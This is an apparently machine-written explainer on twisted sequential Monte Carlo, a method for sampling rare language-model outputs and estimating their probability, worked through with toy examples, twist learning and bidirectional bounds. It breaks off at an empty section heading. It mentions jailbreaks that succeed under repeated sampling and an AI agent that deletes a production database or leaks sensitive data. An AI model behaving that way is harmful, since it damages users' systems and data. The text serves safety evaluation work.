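# Twisted sequential Monte Carlo for sampling and estimating rare language model outputs

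## Rare outputs as a sampling problem

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo is a method for sampling outputs that a language model rarely produces and estimating how probable they are. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The method extends many partial texts in parallel. A learned score, called the twist function, estimates how likely each partial text is to end in the output sought. Partway through, the method uses these scores to copy promising texts and drop others.

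Statisticians and engineers have used sequential Monte Carlo since the 1990s, mostly to track hidden quantities from noisy measurements, and they had a twisted variant well before anyone tried it on language models. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) did so in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, adding a new way to train the twists and bounds for checking the result. They presented the work in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which lists it among that year's best papers.

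Rare outputs matter because models produce far more outputs in use than in testing. Evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Suppose a model does something harmful in one output in a million. A test of 1,000 outputs has a 0.1% chance of catching it, but a billion outputs will contain about a thousand cases. If the rate is one in a billion, a billion outputs still have a 63% chance of containing at least one case. Some failures can do serious damage even if they happen only once. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, mention an agent that deletes a production database or sends out sensitive data.

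Part of this risk comes from the variety of prompts users type. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo deals with another part, the model's own randomness on a fixed prompt. The two are connected because many prompts that look harmless in testing have a small chance of producing the bad output. Jones and colleagues found that even when a model nearly always refuses a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safety training, it can still give useful instructions if someone samples it often enough.

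The obvious way to estimate such a probability is to sample many outputs and count how often the event occurs. If the true probability is μ, the relative standard error of the estimate after N draws is about 1/√(μN). Reducing this to 10% takes about 100/μ draws, enough to see the event about a hundred times. That means 10^8 draws for a one-in-a-million event and roughly 10^11 for μ = 10^-9, a figure Yang and colleagues also give. They timed GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, at 0.0046 seconds per ten-token output on a single A100 GPU. At that speed, 10^11 outputs would take almost fifteen years.

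### The target distribution and its constant

Call the model under study the base model and write p0(s) for the probability that it produces the finished output s on the given prompt. "Base" means only that it stays fixed; it can be a fully trained assistant. Next comes a potential φ(s), a non-negative score for finished outputs that is high for the ones of interest. Together they define the target distribution:

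σ(s) = p0(s)·φ(s) / Z, where Z = the sum of p0(s)·φ(s) over all possible outputs.

Dividing the products by the constant Z, called the partition function, makes them sum to one. Z is also the average potential of the base model's outputs. The task is to sample from σ and to estimate Z, whose meaning depends heavily on the potential.

With a yes/no test, φ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. The target is then the base model restricted to outputs where the event occurs (event-positive samples), with their relative odds unchanged, and Z equals the event's probability μ. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the base model is a small model trained to write simple stories, and φ is 1 when a toxicity classifier gives a story a greater than 99% chance of being toxic.

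The potential can also be the classifier's probability itself, so that a story with a score of 0.3 counts for 0.3. Zhao and colleagues do this in other experiments because it gives a smoother signal to learn from. Z is then the average score, which equals the probability that a judge would call a random output toxic if the judge called each story toxic with the classifier's probability. But Z may be far from the share of stories that a reader would call toxic. If the classifier gives 0.002 to every harmless story and real toxicity occurs once in a million, harmless stories contribute nearly all of Z and make up nearly all samples from σ.

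The third common choice is an exponentiated reward, φ(s) = e^(β·r(s)), where r is a reward, such as a model of human preferences, and β sets how strongly it counts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has this same target when it includes a penalty for drifting from the base model. With this potential, Z is not the probability of an event. An output with reward 2 at β = 1 has a potential of about 7.4, so Z can exceed 1, and adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not σ. Measuring how often a model misbehaves requires the yes/no test, even if one of the smoother potentials is easier to work with.

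### Why the target resists token-by-token sampling

A toy model with two tokens shows the difficulty. The first token is A with probability 0.99 or B with probability 0.01. The second is "bad" with probability 0.0001 after A and 0.1 after B. The potential is 1 if the second token is "bad" and 0 otherwise, so

Z = 0.99·0.0001 + 0.01·0.1 = 0.000099 + 0.001 = 0.001099.

The target assigns about 91% of its probability to (B, bad) and 9% to (A, bad). The base model starts 1% of its outputs with B, but a sampler for the target has to start about 91% of its outputs with B.

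One can learn this only from what tends to follow B, not from the token itself. A naive sampler might draw the first token from the base model and then force the second to be "bad". Every output would be event-positive, but 99% of them would be (A, bad), a path that accounts for only 9% of the model's own bad outputs.

In general, the target's probability for the next token is proportional to the base model's probability for that token times the expected potential of the full text if the base model continues from there. That expectation is over every possible ending. The toy example has two endings per prefix. For GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, Yang and colleagues count about 10^47 possible ten-token outputs. They add that the expectation before the first token is the event probability itself, so computing it exactly would already solve the estimation problem.

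Rejection sampling draws exact samples from the target of a yes/no test by sampling from the base model and discarding every output that fails. It needs 1/Z draws on average for each success, about 910 in the toy example, so it is as inefficient as plain counting. In the toxic story experiment, it could take hundreds of thousands of draws.

### Importance sampling

A cheaper route is to draw from some other distribution, the proposal q, under which the event is common, and then correct for the swap. Each draw gets an importance weight

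w(s) = p0(s)·φ(s) / q(s).

If q gives some probability to every output with p0(s)·φ(s) above zero, the average weight over K draws is an unbiased estimate of Z, meaning it is correct on average over repeated runs. Picking one of the K outputs at random, with probability proportional to its weight, gives an approximate sample from σ.

In the toy example, a proposal that picks each first token half the time and then "bad" half the time gives each of the four outputs probability 0.25. The weight of (A, bad) is 0.000099/0.25 = 0.000396, the weight of (B, bad) is 0.001/0.25 = 0.004, and the two harmless outputs have weight 0. The mean weight is 0.25·(0.000396 + 0.004) = 0.001099, which is Z. Reaching a 10% relative error takes about 235 draws from this proposal, compared with about 91,000 from the base model.

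A better proposal would do better still. If q were equal to σ, every weight would be exactly Z and a single draw would settle the matter. Yang and colleagues split the shortfall from this ideal into two parts. With r for the share of proposal draws that hit the event, the squared relative error of N draws is

(1/N)·[(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different ways in which the event can happen. For the half-and-half proposal r is 0.5, the first term is 1 and the second about 1.34. So most of the remaining error comes from treating (A, bad) and (B, bad) as equally likely when one is ten times as probable as the other.

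The second term is the dangerous one. For example, a proposal could keep the base model's distribution over the first token and then choose "bad" with probability 1/2. Half of its draws would hit the event, which looks like success. But (A, bad) has weight 0.0002, while (B, bad) has weight 0.2 and turns up only once in 200 draws on average. A batch of 100 draws misses (B, bad) about 60% of the time, which leaves an estimate near 0.0001, about one eleventh of the true value.

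The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common diagnostic, but it fails to catch this. It is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative as the weighted batch. It is about 50 in the batches that miss (B, bad), which seems fine, and drops to about 1 in a batch that contains one (B, bad). A low value is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high value is little evidence that the estimate is accurate because, as Yang and colleagues warn, it reflects only the parts of the event that the sampler has happened to visit.

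These problems get worse as texts get longer, because the weight of a whole text is the product of the ratios of base probability to proposal probability at every token. If the proposal is off by 10% in the same direction at each of 50 tokens, the weight is off by a factor of more than 100.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling looks at the weights only once the texts are complete, when a draw that went wrong at the third token has already used up its full share of computation. Sequential Monte Carlo steps in earlier. It keeps K partial texts, called particles, and repeats three operations:

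1. Extend each particle by one token from the proposal.
2. Give each particle an incremental weight for that token.
3. Resample: fill each of the K places with a copy of one of the current particles, chosen at random in proportion to weight. Heavy particles tend to get several copies and light ones tend to disappear.

At the final step the sampler keeps the weights and skips the resampling.

The weights need something to aim at before the text is finished, so the user chooses a series of intermediate targets, one for each length. Write π̃_t for the unnormalised score that the intermediate target gives to a text of t tokens. The incremental weight is

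w_t = π̃_t(first t tokens) / [π̃_(t−1)(first t−1 tokens) · q(token t | first t−1 tokens)].

The last target must be the true one, p0·φ, but the others can be chosen freely. The estimate of Z is the product of the average weights at steps 1 through T. Each average estimates the factor by which the normalising constant changes from one target to the next, and these factors multiply to Z. The pseudocode in the paper by Zhao and colleagues stops the product at T−1, but this appears to be a slip, because it would leave out the only step where the potential enters, and their formal statement runs to T.

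Suppose we run the toy example with four particles and the half-and-half proposal, using the simplest first intermediate target, the base model with no foresight. If two particles draw A and two draw B, the weights are 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for each A and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for each B, with an average of 1. Each resampled particle is A with probability 0.99, so all four are A 96% of the time. If two of those four then draw "bad", each of the two has weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The average over all four is 0.0001, so the estimate is 1 × 0.0001, again eleven times too low. In the rare run where a B survives resampling and then draws "bad", its weight is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.05 or more, at least 45 times too high.

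The estimator is still unbiased. Resampling picks each particle with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight, and the average weight in the product multiplies by that total, so the totals cancel. In expectation, each particle contributes what it would have contributed without resampling. In the run above, each place has a 0.99 chance of A and a 0.01 chance of B, so the expected second weight is 0.99·0.0001 + 0.01·0.1 = 0.001099. Zhao and colleagues use a more general proof. They treat all the tokens and resampling choices of a run as one large random draw, and show that the product of averages is an ordinary importance weight for that draw.

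The estimate is unbiased for any intermediate targets, even ones as poor as these, but unbiasedness only guarantees the average over many runs, and here nearly every single run would mislead. Resampling did harm because the first target favoured prefixes that are probable under the base model, without accounting for where they lead. Twist functions are meant to supply that information.

The sampler can also resample less often, for instance only when the effective sample size falls below some threshold. It then multiplies each sample's incremental weights together between resampling steps, and the estimate stays unbiased if the resampling times are fixed in advance. Without resampling, the method reduces to importance sampling.

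### Two directions of KL divergence

Besides Z, we want to know how closely the samples follow the target. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the probabilities under two distributions. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it depends on which of them the samples in the average are drawn from.

KL(q‖σ) averages over the sampler's outputs. It is large when the sampler often produces outputs that are very rare under the target, but it is barely affected by outputs the sampler leaves out. In the toy example, a sampler that always writes (B, bad) scores 0.09, close to the ideal of 0, although it never produces (A, bad).

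KL(σ‖q) averages over the target's outputs, so it penalises a proposal for missing any of them. It is infinite for that same sampler. For the half-and-half proposal, KL(σ‖q) is only 1.08 because the proposal covers both bad outputs, but KL(q‖σ) is infinite because half of its draws are harmless and the target gives those zero probability.

In a search for failures, an omission is a kind of failure that never appears in the samples. Standard reinforcement learning methods minimise KL(q‖σ), which can be small even when q omits some of the outputs in σ. Zhao and colleagues argue for measuring the divergence in both directions. Both calculations require log Z, since Z is part of σ, so sample quality and the probability estimate have to be checked together.

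## Learning twist functions and sampling with them

A twist function ψ takes a partial text and returns a positive number. The sampler multiplies this number by the partial text's probability under the base model to get the unnormalised intermediate target. At the last step, the true potential φ replaces the twist, so the final target is correct however bad the twists are.

### The optimal twist

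The ideal intermediate target for prefixes of t tokens is the target distribution's own distribution over those prefixes, meaning how often each opening occurs among samples from σ. Summing σ over all possible endings gives

σ(prefix) = p0(prefix) · [sum over endings of p0(ending | prefix)·φ(full text)] / Z.

The bracket is the optimal twist, ψ*, which is the average potential of the finished text if the base model continues from that prefix. With a yes/no test, it is the probability that the event will happen. In the toy example, the chance of "bad" is ψ*(A) = 0.0001 after first token A and ψ*(B) = 0.1 after first token B.

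Only the ratios between twist values for prefixes of the same length matter. If we multiply all the values at one length by ten, the weights at that step grow tenfold and the weights at the next step shrink tenfold.

The optimal twists also obey a one-step recursion:

ψ*(prefix) = sum over next tokens x of p0(x | prefix)·ψ*(prefix + x).

For a finished text, ψ* equals φ. In the toy example, working backwards from the finished texts gives the empty text a twist of 0.99·0.0001 + 0.01·0.1 = 0.001099, which is Z. With a real vocabulary, the recursion has far too many endings to compute, so we need to approximate ψ*.

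Looking ahead in this way comes from statistics. In tracking, a new measurement arrives at every step and the intermediate targets can use the measurements so far, but a potential that applies only to finished texts provides no information until the end. Briers, Doucet and Maskell (2010) and Whiteley and Lee (2014) worked on targets that take later information into account, and *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026), a paper on diffusion models for text, credits Whiteley and Lee with using twists to guide the earlier steps. Lew and colleagues applied sequential Monte Carlo to language models in 2023, but Zhao and colleagues point out that this work used information about the current token or a few tokens ahead and did not learn twists.

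Twists can also be designed by hand or estimated by sampling from the base model. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes hand-designed twists, which might reward a partial sentence for containing words typical of the desired grammatical construction. This works if someone knows what the early signs look like. The sampling approach has the base model finish each prefix M times and averages the potentials. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) starts from this approach in a related kind of model and replaces it with a trained network, because the computation grows in proportion to M. For rare events, M would have to be very large. Even in the toy example, it takes 10,000 completions of A on average to see one "bad".

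### The twist-induced proposal

With twisted targets, the incremental weight for any proposal q is

w = [p0(x | prefix) / q(x | prefix)] · [ψ(prefix + x) / ψ(prefix)],

where x is the token just drawn. The weight varies with x unless q is proportional to p0·ψ. That choice is the twist-induced proposal:

q(x | prefix) = p0(x | prefix)·ψ(prefix + x) / N(prefix).

Here N(prefix) is the sum of p0(x | prefix)·ψ(prefix + x) over the whole vocabulary. Substituting this q into the weight cancels everything that depends on x and leaves

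w = N(prefix) / ψ(prefix).

The weight is now the same whichever token the sampler draws, so the draw adds no variance to it, and no other proposal for a single token can do better. What remains is a check on the twists themselves. N is the average twist one token later, so the weight compares the twist of a prefix with what the later twists imply it should have been. For optimal twists the recursion makes the two equal and the weight is 1. (The empty text counts as having twist 1, so the first weight is Z.)

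This proposal is optimal only if the sampler resamples after every token. If it resamples every five tokens, the best proposal would weigh all five-token continuations together, which is impractical.

Zhao and colleagues also learn a twist ψ for finished texts and use it to choose the last token, because using φ in the proposal would mean running the classifier on the text with every possible last token, tens of thousands for each particle. They then run the classifier once on each of the K finished texts and multiply that text's weight by φ/ψ, which corrects for any error in the last twist.

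One can also draw tokens from the base model and use the twists only for resampling. But resampling can only copy sequences that have already been drawn. In the toy example, four draws from the base model usually include no B, and resampling then cannot produce one, even with perfect twists.

### What happens when the twists are wrong

With optimal twists, the toy proposal picks B with probability 0.001/0.001099, or 91%, which matches the target distribution. The first weight is 0.001099 for every particle. At the second step the twist is φ itself, so the sampler always picks "bad", and the weight is 0.0001/0.0001 = 1 after A and 0.1/0.1 = 1 after B. Every run therefore returns exactly 0.001099, even with a single particle.

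Now suppose ψ(A) is 0.001, ten times too high. Then N is 0.99·0.001 + 0.01·0.1 = 0.00199, and the proposal picks A about half the time. The second weight is 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1 after A and still 1 after B. A run with one particle therefore returns either 0.000199 or 0.00199, and neither is right. But the mean is

0.497·0.000199 + 0.503·0.00199 = 0.001099.

The error increases the variance but leaves the estimate unbiased. Averaging about 66 such runs reduces the relative error to 10%. Reaching the same relative error takes 235 draws with the half-and-half proposal and 91,000 with plain counting.

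Underestimating ψ(B) can be much worse than overestimating it. If ψ(B) is 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the proposal picks B only 1% of the time. Then 99% of runs return 0.0001 and 1% return 0.1, so the estimate is unbiased but of little practical use. If ψ(B) is exactly zero, the sampler never visits B and every run returns 0.000099. The estimate is now biased because the sampler can no longer reach every text with a positive potential, but it looks excellent because all the runs agree.

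It is usually safer to overrate a prefix than to underrate it, because overrating wastes particles, while underrating can make the sampler miss most of the event's probability.

### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues train a neural network with parameters θ to output the twists. Write π_t for the twisted target over prefixes of t tokens, which is p0·ψ divided by its own constant Z_t. Contrastive twist learning (CTL) minimises

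L(θ) = sum over t from 1 to T of KL(σ_t ‖ π_t),

where σ_t is the true target's distribution over prefixes of that length. Each term is zero when the twists of that length are optimal up to a constant.

Writing out one term shows how to train on it:

KL(σ_t ‖ π_t) = average over σ_t of [log σ_t − log p0 − log ψ] + log Z_t.

Only log ψ and log Z_t depend on θ. Since Z_t is the sum of p0·ψ over all prefixes, the gradient of its logarithm is the average of the gradient of log ψ under π_t. The direction of improvement is therefore

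(average of ∇ log ψ over σ_t) − (average of ∇ log ψ over π_t).

The first term raises the twist on prefixes of target samples, and the second lowers it on prefixes that are likely under the current twists. Training stops when the two distributions match. Energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised score for data, have a gradient of the same form.

In the toy example, suppose all twists start at 1, so that π_1 is the base model. A has probability 0.09 under the target and 0.99 under π_1, so the push on log ψ(A) is 0.09 − 0.99 = −0.90. B has probability 0.91 under the target and 0.01 under π_1, so the push on log ψ(B) is +0.90. Both pushes are zero when ψ(B) is 1,000 times ψ(A), which is the correct ratio.

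CTL uses the mass-covering direction of the KL divergence, which penalises omissions. This divergence becomes very large when the twists nearly rule out an opening that the target uses, which is the dangerous error in the toy example. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, chose the same direction for a training method that needs samples of bad outputs. They argue that a model trained to be helpful can settle for one or a few kinds of good answer, but a search for bad outputs should cover as many kinds as possible. Zhao and colleagues also hope that, if learning goes badly for short prefixes, matching every length separately will make the sampler less likely to prune openings that would have ended well.

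### Where the training samples come from

The first term of the gradient needs samples from the target, which we lack. In some tasks, we can get them directly from the base model. Suppose the task is to fill in 15 tokens that lead up to a given 10-token ending. If we sample 25 tokens from the base model and treat the last 10 as the given ending, the first 15 are an exact target sample for that ending. Zhao and colleagues use this method to train one network that takes the ending as an extra input. It does not help with a fixed rare event, because the event almost never occurs in samples from the base model.

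Rejection sampling also gives exact samples, and the computation it requires may be acceptable if it is needed only during training. Otherwise, the method runs the current sampler to generate K complete texts, weights them by the true potential, and trains on them as approximate target samples. To train on shorter prefixes, it truncates the same texts and keeps their final weights.

The second term needs samples from π_t, whose normalizing constant Z_t is unknown. As with the first term, the method draws prefixes from a proposal and reweights them, but it computes the weights from the current twist on those prefixes instead of the true potential on full texts.

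Training on exact samples can improve CTL. On toxic stories, with the same number of training samples, Zhao and colleagues measured a KL(σ‖q) of 2.68 for CTL with exact samples and 3.22 with approximate ones. On negative product reviews, which are much easier to sample, approximate samples did no worse than exact ones (0.60 against 0.64).

Training on the sampler's own output can also leave parts of the target uncovered. The objective penalises twists for neglecting any part of the target, but the estimated gradient reflects only the parts that the sampler has found. If a batch in the toy example contains some texts that start with B but its only event-positive samples are (A, bad), the update lowers ψ(B) when it should raise it.

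### Other losses, and the link to reinforcement learning

Several older methods in effect learn a twist, and Zhao and colleagues put three of them into the same framework. Soft Q-learning penalises violations of the one-step recursion. Lioutas and colleagues (2022) used it with sequential Monte Carlo for self-driving. SIXO, from Lawson and colleagues (2022), trains a classifier to tell target prefixes from base-model prefixes. The classifier's ideal odds are σ(prefix)/p0(prefix), which equals ψ*/Z. In the toy example, these odds are 91 for B and 0.091 for A. FUDGE, from Yang and Klein (2021), trains a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have the desired property.

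| Loss | What it fits | Texts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | The target's distribution over prefixes | Target samples, and prefixes reweighted by the current twist |
| Soft Q-learning | The log twist, to the log of the average twist one token later | Texts from any source |
| SIXO | The odds that a prefix comes from the target and not the base model | Target samples and base-model samples |
| FUDGE | The probability that a prefix ends in the property sought | Completions by the base model |

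These differences in training data matter when the event is rare. FUDGE needs texts completed by the base model, or it would learn the wrong probability, so with ordinary prefixes, positive examples are only as frequent as the event itself. Soft Q-learning can use any text, but it fits the logarithm of the potential at the last step. With a yes/no test, this logarithm is log 0 for every failure, so one has to add a small constant to the potential. SIXO needs target samples, as CTL does, but its negative examples are exact samples from the base model.

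Soft Q-learning takes its name from reinforcement learning, where a value function predicts the future reward from a given state. Here the state is the partial text and the action is the next token. If we treat the potential as the reward, the optimal twist is the base model's ordinary value function. Mudgal and colleagues (2023) took this view and called their learned functions prefix scorers.

The second link applies to the exponentiated reward, φ = e^(β·r). Writing the twist as ψ = e^(β·Q) turns the recursion into

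Q(prefix) = (1/β) · log [sum over x of p0(x | prefix)·e^(β·Q(prefix + x))].

This is the soft Bellman equation for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the base model. It is called "soft" because the right side is close to the average value of the possible next tokens when β is small and close to the highest value when β is large. The twist corresponds to the critic, which evaluates states, and the proposal corresponds to the actor, which chooses tokens.

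Finding the best action may be enough in reinforcement learning, but twisted sequential Monte Carlo aims to sample from the target distribution. Always taking the token with the highest p0·ψ does not achieve this. In the toy example, it would always produce (B, bad). Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also keeps the weights, so an inaccurate value function does not bias the estimate of Z.

### Choosing a network

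The proposal needs a twist for every possible next token at every step, so the network has to produce all of them in one pass, as a language model does with its next-token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues have it output log ψ and start it near zero. All twists are then close to 1, and the first samples come almost exactly from the base model. They tried several designs:

- A linear head is a single new output layer on top of the frozen base model. It adds almost no cost, but it had too little capacity and gave worse KL divergences than the other designs.
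- A small multilayer head has three layers on top of the frozen base model. It costs little compared with running the base model and generally worked well. They used it for the yes/no toxicity test and for the reviews.
- A separate transformer is a copy of the base model, retrained to output twists. It roughly doubles the computation of a forward pass and needs much more memory in training. It was not always better than the small head, but it did well on toxic stories with the smoother potential. For filling in text they gave it a multilayer head of its own.

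All of these experiments used small models and ran on a single GPU in at most nine hours per method. With a large base model, a second network of the same size adds a lot of computation. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, argue that large twist networks are impractical because the twist must be evaluated repeatedly. They use a small head instead and find that it performs poorly when the target is unlikely under the base model.

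### The cold start

At the start of training, the twists are all close to 1, so the sampler behaves like the base model. Under a yes/no potential, a text without the event has weight zero. If none of the K texts contains the event, the first term of the gradient cannot be estimated. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the twists receive no learning signal until a sample happens to contain the event.

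They overcame this problem in their own yes/no experiment because the event was not too rare. They used 1,000 particles in each of 5,000 updates, or about 5 million texts in all. If one story in 300,000 qualifies, the first positive appears after about 300 updates on average. For an event with probability 10^-9, it would take about a million updates, 200 times as many as they ran.

A smoother potential avoids this problem. If φ is the classifier's probability of toxicity, every text has some weight, and slightly toxic texts help guide learning toward very toxic ones. In limited tests, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a reward threshold did worse than an exponentiated reward, and they suspected that the threshold's missing signal was the cause.

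But a smoother potential changes the target distribution. Kim and colleagues measured this for toxic stories, using the potential (probability of toxicity)^β. At β = 1, rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of the base model's stories, but the accepted stories had an average toxicity of only 0.38. At β = 10, the average rose to 0.91 and the acceptance rate fell to 0.06%. Accepted samples therefore become rare again as the smooth potential gets closer to the event.

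One can still train the twists on the smooth potential and then estimate the event's probability with the yes/no test in the final weight. The estimate is unbiased as long as every text in the event can still be sampled under the twists. Its variance depends on whether partial texts that are likely to get a high smooth score are also likely to lead to the event. This probably holds fairly well for toxicity. For a yes/no event such as an agent deleting a database, there may be no score that distinguishes near misses from other misses.

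Kim and colleagues try to approach the target in stages. They train a copy of the base model on the sampler's output, learn new twists for the copy and repeat. To keep the target fixed, they multiply the potential by the ratio of the original model's probability to the copy's. With β = 10, KL(σ‖q) fell modestly, from 7.97 to 7.03 in the first round and to 7.02 in the second. At a divergence of 7, the proposal typically gives an output drawn from the target about a thousandth of its probability under the target.

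Yang and colleagues object that CTL needs event-positive samples to train on when the potential is a yes/no test, and that finding them "can itself be a rare-event problem". Their method avoids this by training on a differentiable substitute for the event. They are right about the worst case, where no partial signal exists and finding the first positive takes about 1/μ draws. Even then, CTL could in principle need fewer draws than plain counting, which takes about 100/μ for a 10% error, because each positive makes the next one easier to find. But a single positive shows only one way the event can happen, and a sampler using twists trained on it may produce many samples of that kind and miss the others.

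## Checking the samples and the estimate

Twists that have learned only one way for the event to happen can give wrong results that look flawless. In the toy example, suppose ψ(A) is correct at 0.0001, but ψ(B) is 0.000001, which is 100,000 times too low. The proposal then starts a text with B only once in about 9,900 draws. Every text that starts with A gives the same estimate, 0.000099, which is eleven times too low.

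In 99% of runs with 100 particles, no particle starts with B. All the weights are then equal, the effective sample size is 100, its maximum, and the event occurs in all 100 outputs. Repeating the run rarely helps, since ten runs all give the same estimate about 90% of the time. The estimator is still unbiased because rare, very large estimates offset the usual low ones. For example, a single-particle run that starts with B returns 9.9, about 9,000 times the true value. But a probability can't be 9.9, so someone who saw that estimate might well discard it as a bug.

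Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, warn that this pattern is common when estimating constants like Z. They add that comparing several methods is a weak safeguard, because very different algorithms can agree closely on a value that is far off. The effective sample size is also least reliable when the proposal is far from the target, which is when a check is most needed. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) tests the usual formula on a bell curve, using a proposal shifted to one side. The formula overstates the true effective sample size in every case, and the error grows with the shift.

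### Bounds from below and above

The estimate from one run, Ẑ, is unbiased and never negative, so the chance that it is at least a times Z is at most 1/a. There is no similar limit on how often it is too low. Unbiasedness also makes the average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs a lower bound on log Z.

An upper bound is harder to obtain because it requires showing that no regions of high probability have been missed, while a lower bound only requires finding such regions, as Grosse and colleagues explain. They obtain an upper bound by starting from an exact sample from the target and running the sampler backwards. They call the combination of the two bounds bidirectional Monte Carlo.

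Zhao and colleagues introduce a version that runs forwards and keeps the exact sample alive among the particles:

1. Put the first token of the exact sample in one slot, chosen at random. Draw the first tokens for the other K−1 slots from the proposal.
2. Weight all K particles as usual, including the kept one.
3. When resampling, choose a new slot at random and copy the kept prefix into it. Fill the other K−1 slots by the usual draw from all K particles, which may copy the kept prefix again.
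4. Extend the kept slot with the next token of the exact sample, and every other slot, including any extra copies, with a token from the proposal. Then return to step 2.

The estimate is the product of the average weights, as in an ordinary run.

To see why this gives an upper bound, let S be everything random in a run: all the tokens and all the resampling choices. Write q_run(S) for the probability of S in an ordinary run and σ_run(S) for its probability in a run with a kept sample. The two differ only in how they treat the path of the kept text. An ordinary run draws its tokens with probability q(path), and selects it at each step with probability w_t divided by the total weight. A run with a kept sample draws the path from the target, with probability σ(path), and gives it a random slot, with probability 1/K at each step. The ratio is therefore

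σ_run(S)/q_run(S) = [σ(path)/q(path)] · product over t of [average weight at step t / w_t].

The path's own weights multiply to p0·φ/q, which is Z·σ(path)/q(path). Substituting this leaves

σ_run(S)/q_run(S) = Ẑ(S)/Z, or log Ẑ(S) = log Z + log[σ_run(S)/q_run(S)].

Averaging the last equation over each kind of run gives

- ordinary runs: average of log Ẑ = log Z − KL(q_run‖σ_run)
- runs with a kept sample: average of log Ẑ = log Z + KL(σ_run‖q_run)

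A KL divergence is never negative, so the first average is at most log Z and the second is at least log Z. Zhao and colleagues adapted this argument from *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023), which derives such bounds for importance sampling in general.

### The bounds in the toy example

With one particle, a run is a single text, and the kept sample is the whole run. Ordinary runs almost always return 0.000099, while 91% of target samples are (B, bad), for which the estimate is 9.9. In natural logarithms:

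- lower bound: 0.9999·log(0.000099) + 0.0001·log(9.9) = −9.22
- upper bound: 0.09·log(0.000099) + 0.91·log(9.9) = +1.26

The true value of log Z is −6.81. The upper bound of +1.26 is uninformative because it corresponds to Z = 3.5, and a probability can't exceed 1. But the gap of 10.5 between the bounds clearly shows that something is wrong. With the milder error from the previous section, where ψ(A) is ten times too high and ψ(B) is correct, the bounds are −7.37 and −6.43. With optimal twists, both bounds equal −6.81.

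Adding particles brings the bounds closer together, and they converge for any proposal that can produce every output with nonzero probability under the target, though this can be slow. With the bad twists, 100 particles and no resampling, the bounds are −9.15 and −2.92. The lower bound has hardly moved because ordinary runs need thousands of particles before they are likely to include a B.

The procedure can run with one exact sample, but the result may be misleading. In the toy example, there is a 9% chance that the exact sample is (A, bad). If it is, a single-particle run returns 0.000099 again, and the two bounds appear to agree. The upper bound holds for the average over exact samples, so a careful check uses several.

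### From the gap to the quality of the samples

The same gap limits how far the sampler's outputs can be from the target. Suppose a run ends by picking one of its K texts with probability proportional to its weight. That text is only part of S, and discarding the rest of S cannot increase a KL divergence. The KL divergence between the picked text's distribution and the target is therefore at most KL(q_run‖σ_run) in one direction and KL(σ_run‖q_run) in the other. The divergences in the two directions sum to at most the upper bound minus the lower bound.

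How small the gap should be depends on the purpose. Grosse and colleagues regard errors of a few nats (units of the natural logarithm) as negligible when comparing statistical models, but an error of three nats is a factor of 20, which is large when estimating how often a model misbehaves. The gap can also be very small even if the sampler almost never produces some kinds of failure. If one kind makes up 1% of the target, and the sampler produces it a hundred times too rarely but is otherwise perfect, the two divergences add up to only 0.046 nats.

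An estimate of log Z also makes it possible to evaluate methods that have nothing to do with twists. Let q be any model that we can sample from and that gives a probability for each text, such as a fine-tuned language model. Then

KL(q‖σ) = average over q of [log q − log(p0·φ)] + log Z

KL(σ‖q) = average over σ of [log(p0·φ) − log q] − log Z.

The second line also needs exact target samples. An error in log Z shifts every method's score by the same amount, so it does not change their ranking. The error also cancels when we add the two directions.

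Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for fine-tuning language models, minimises only KL(q‖σ). Computing KL(σ‖q) as well can reveal parts of the target σ to which the trained model q gives too little probability.

### Where exact samples come from

Rejection sampling gives exact samples when the potential is a yes/no test. It also does so when the potential is a classifier's probability, by accepting each text with that probability.

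For infilling, we can also get exact samples for the bounds with the faster method used in training, which samples a text and its ending together. This works for any condition that we can sample given the text, because the pair has the same probability as if we had drawn the condition first and then a text from the target for that condition. But we cannot choose which condition we get. If we need a judge's verdict of "toxic" and that verdict is rare, we have to keep sampling until it appears, which amounts to rejection sampling.

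When an event is too rare to sample from the base model, the upper bound is usually unavailable. Using one of the sampler's own outputs as the kept text instead removes the guarantee. Grosse and colleagues point out that with approximate samples, the supposed upper bound can fall below the true value if the sampler has missed an important region. In the toy example with the bad twists, the sampler's output is almost always (A, bad). Keeping that output gives 0.000099 from both directions, so the gap is zero.

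Even when rejection sampling is feasible, collecting 20 exact samples takes about 20/Z draws, and counting the events among those draws already gives Z to within about 22%. The bounds can narrow Z down further, but for a yes/no event they are more useful as a test of the sampler. One could validate a method on an event that occurs once in 100,000 outputs and then apply it to one that occurs once in a billion. Grosse and colleagues propose something similar. They measure accuracy on simulated data, where exact samples take no extra work to obtain, and treat it as a rough guide to accuracy on real data, without a guarantee. A method that works on one event can still fail on another. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, warn that methods with a learned proposal may fail if the definition of the event changes after training.

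### The 2024 experiments

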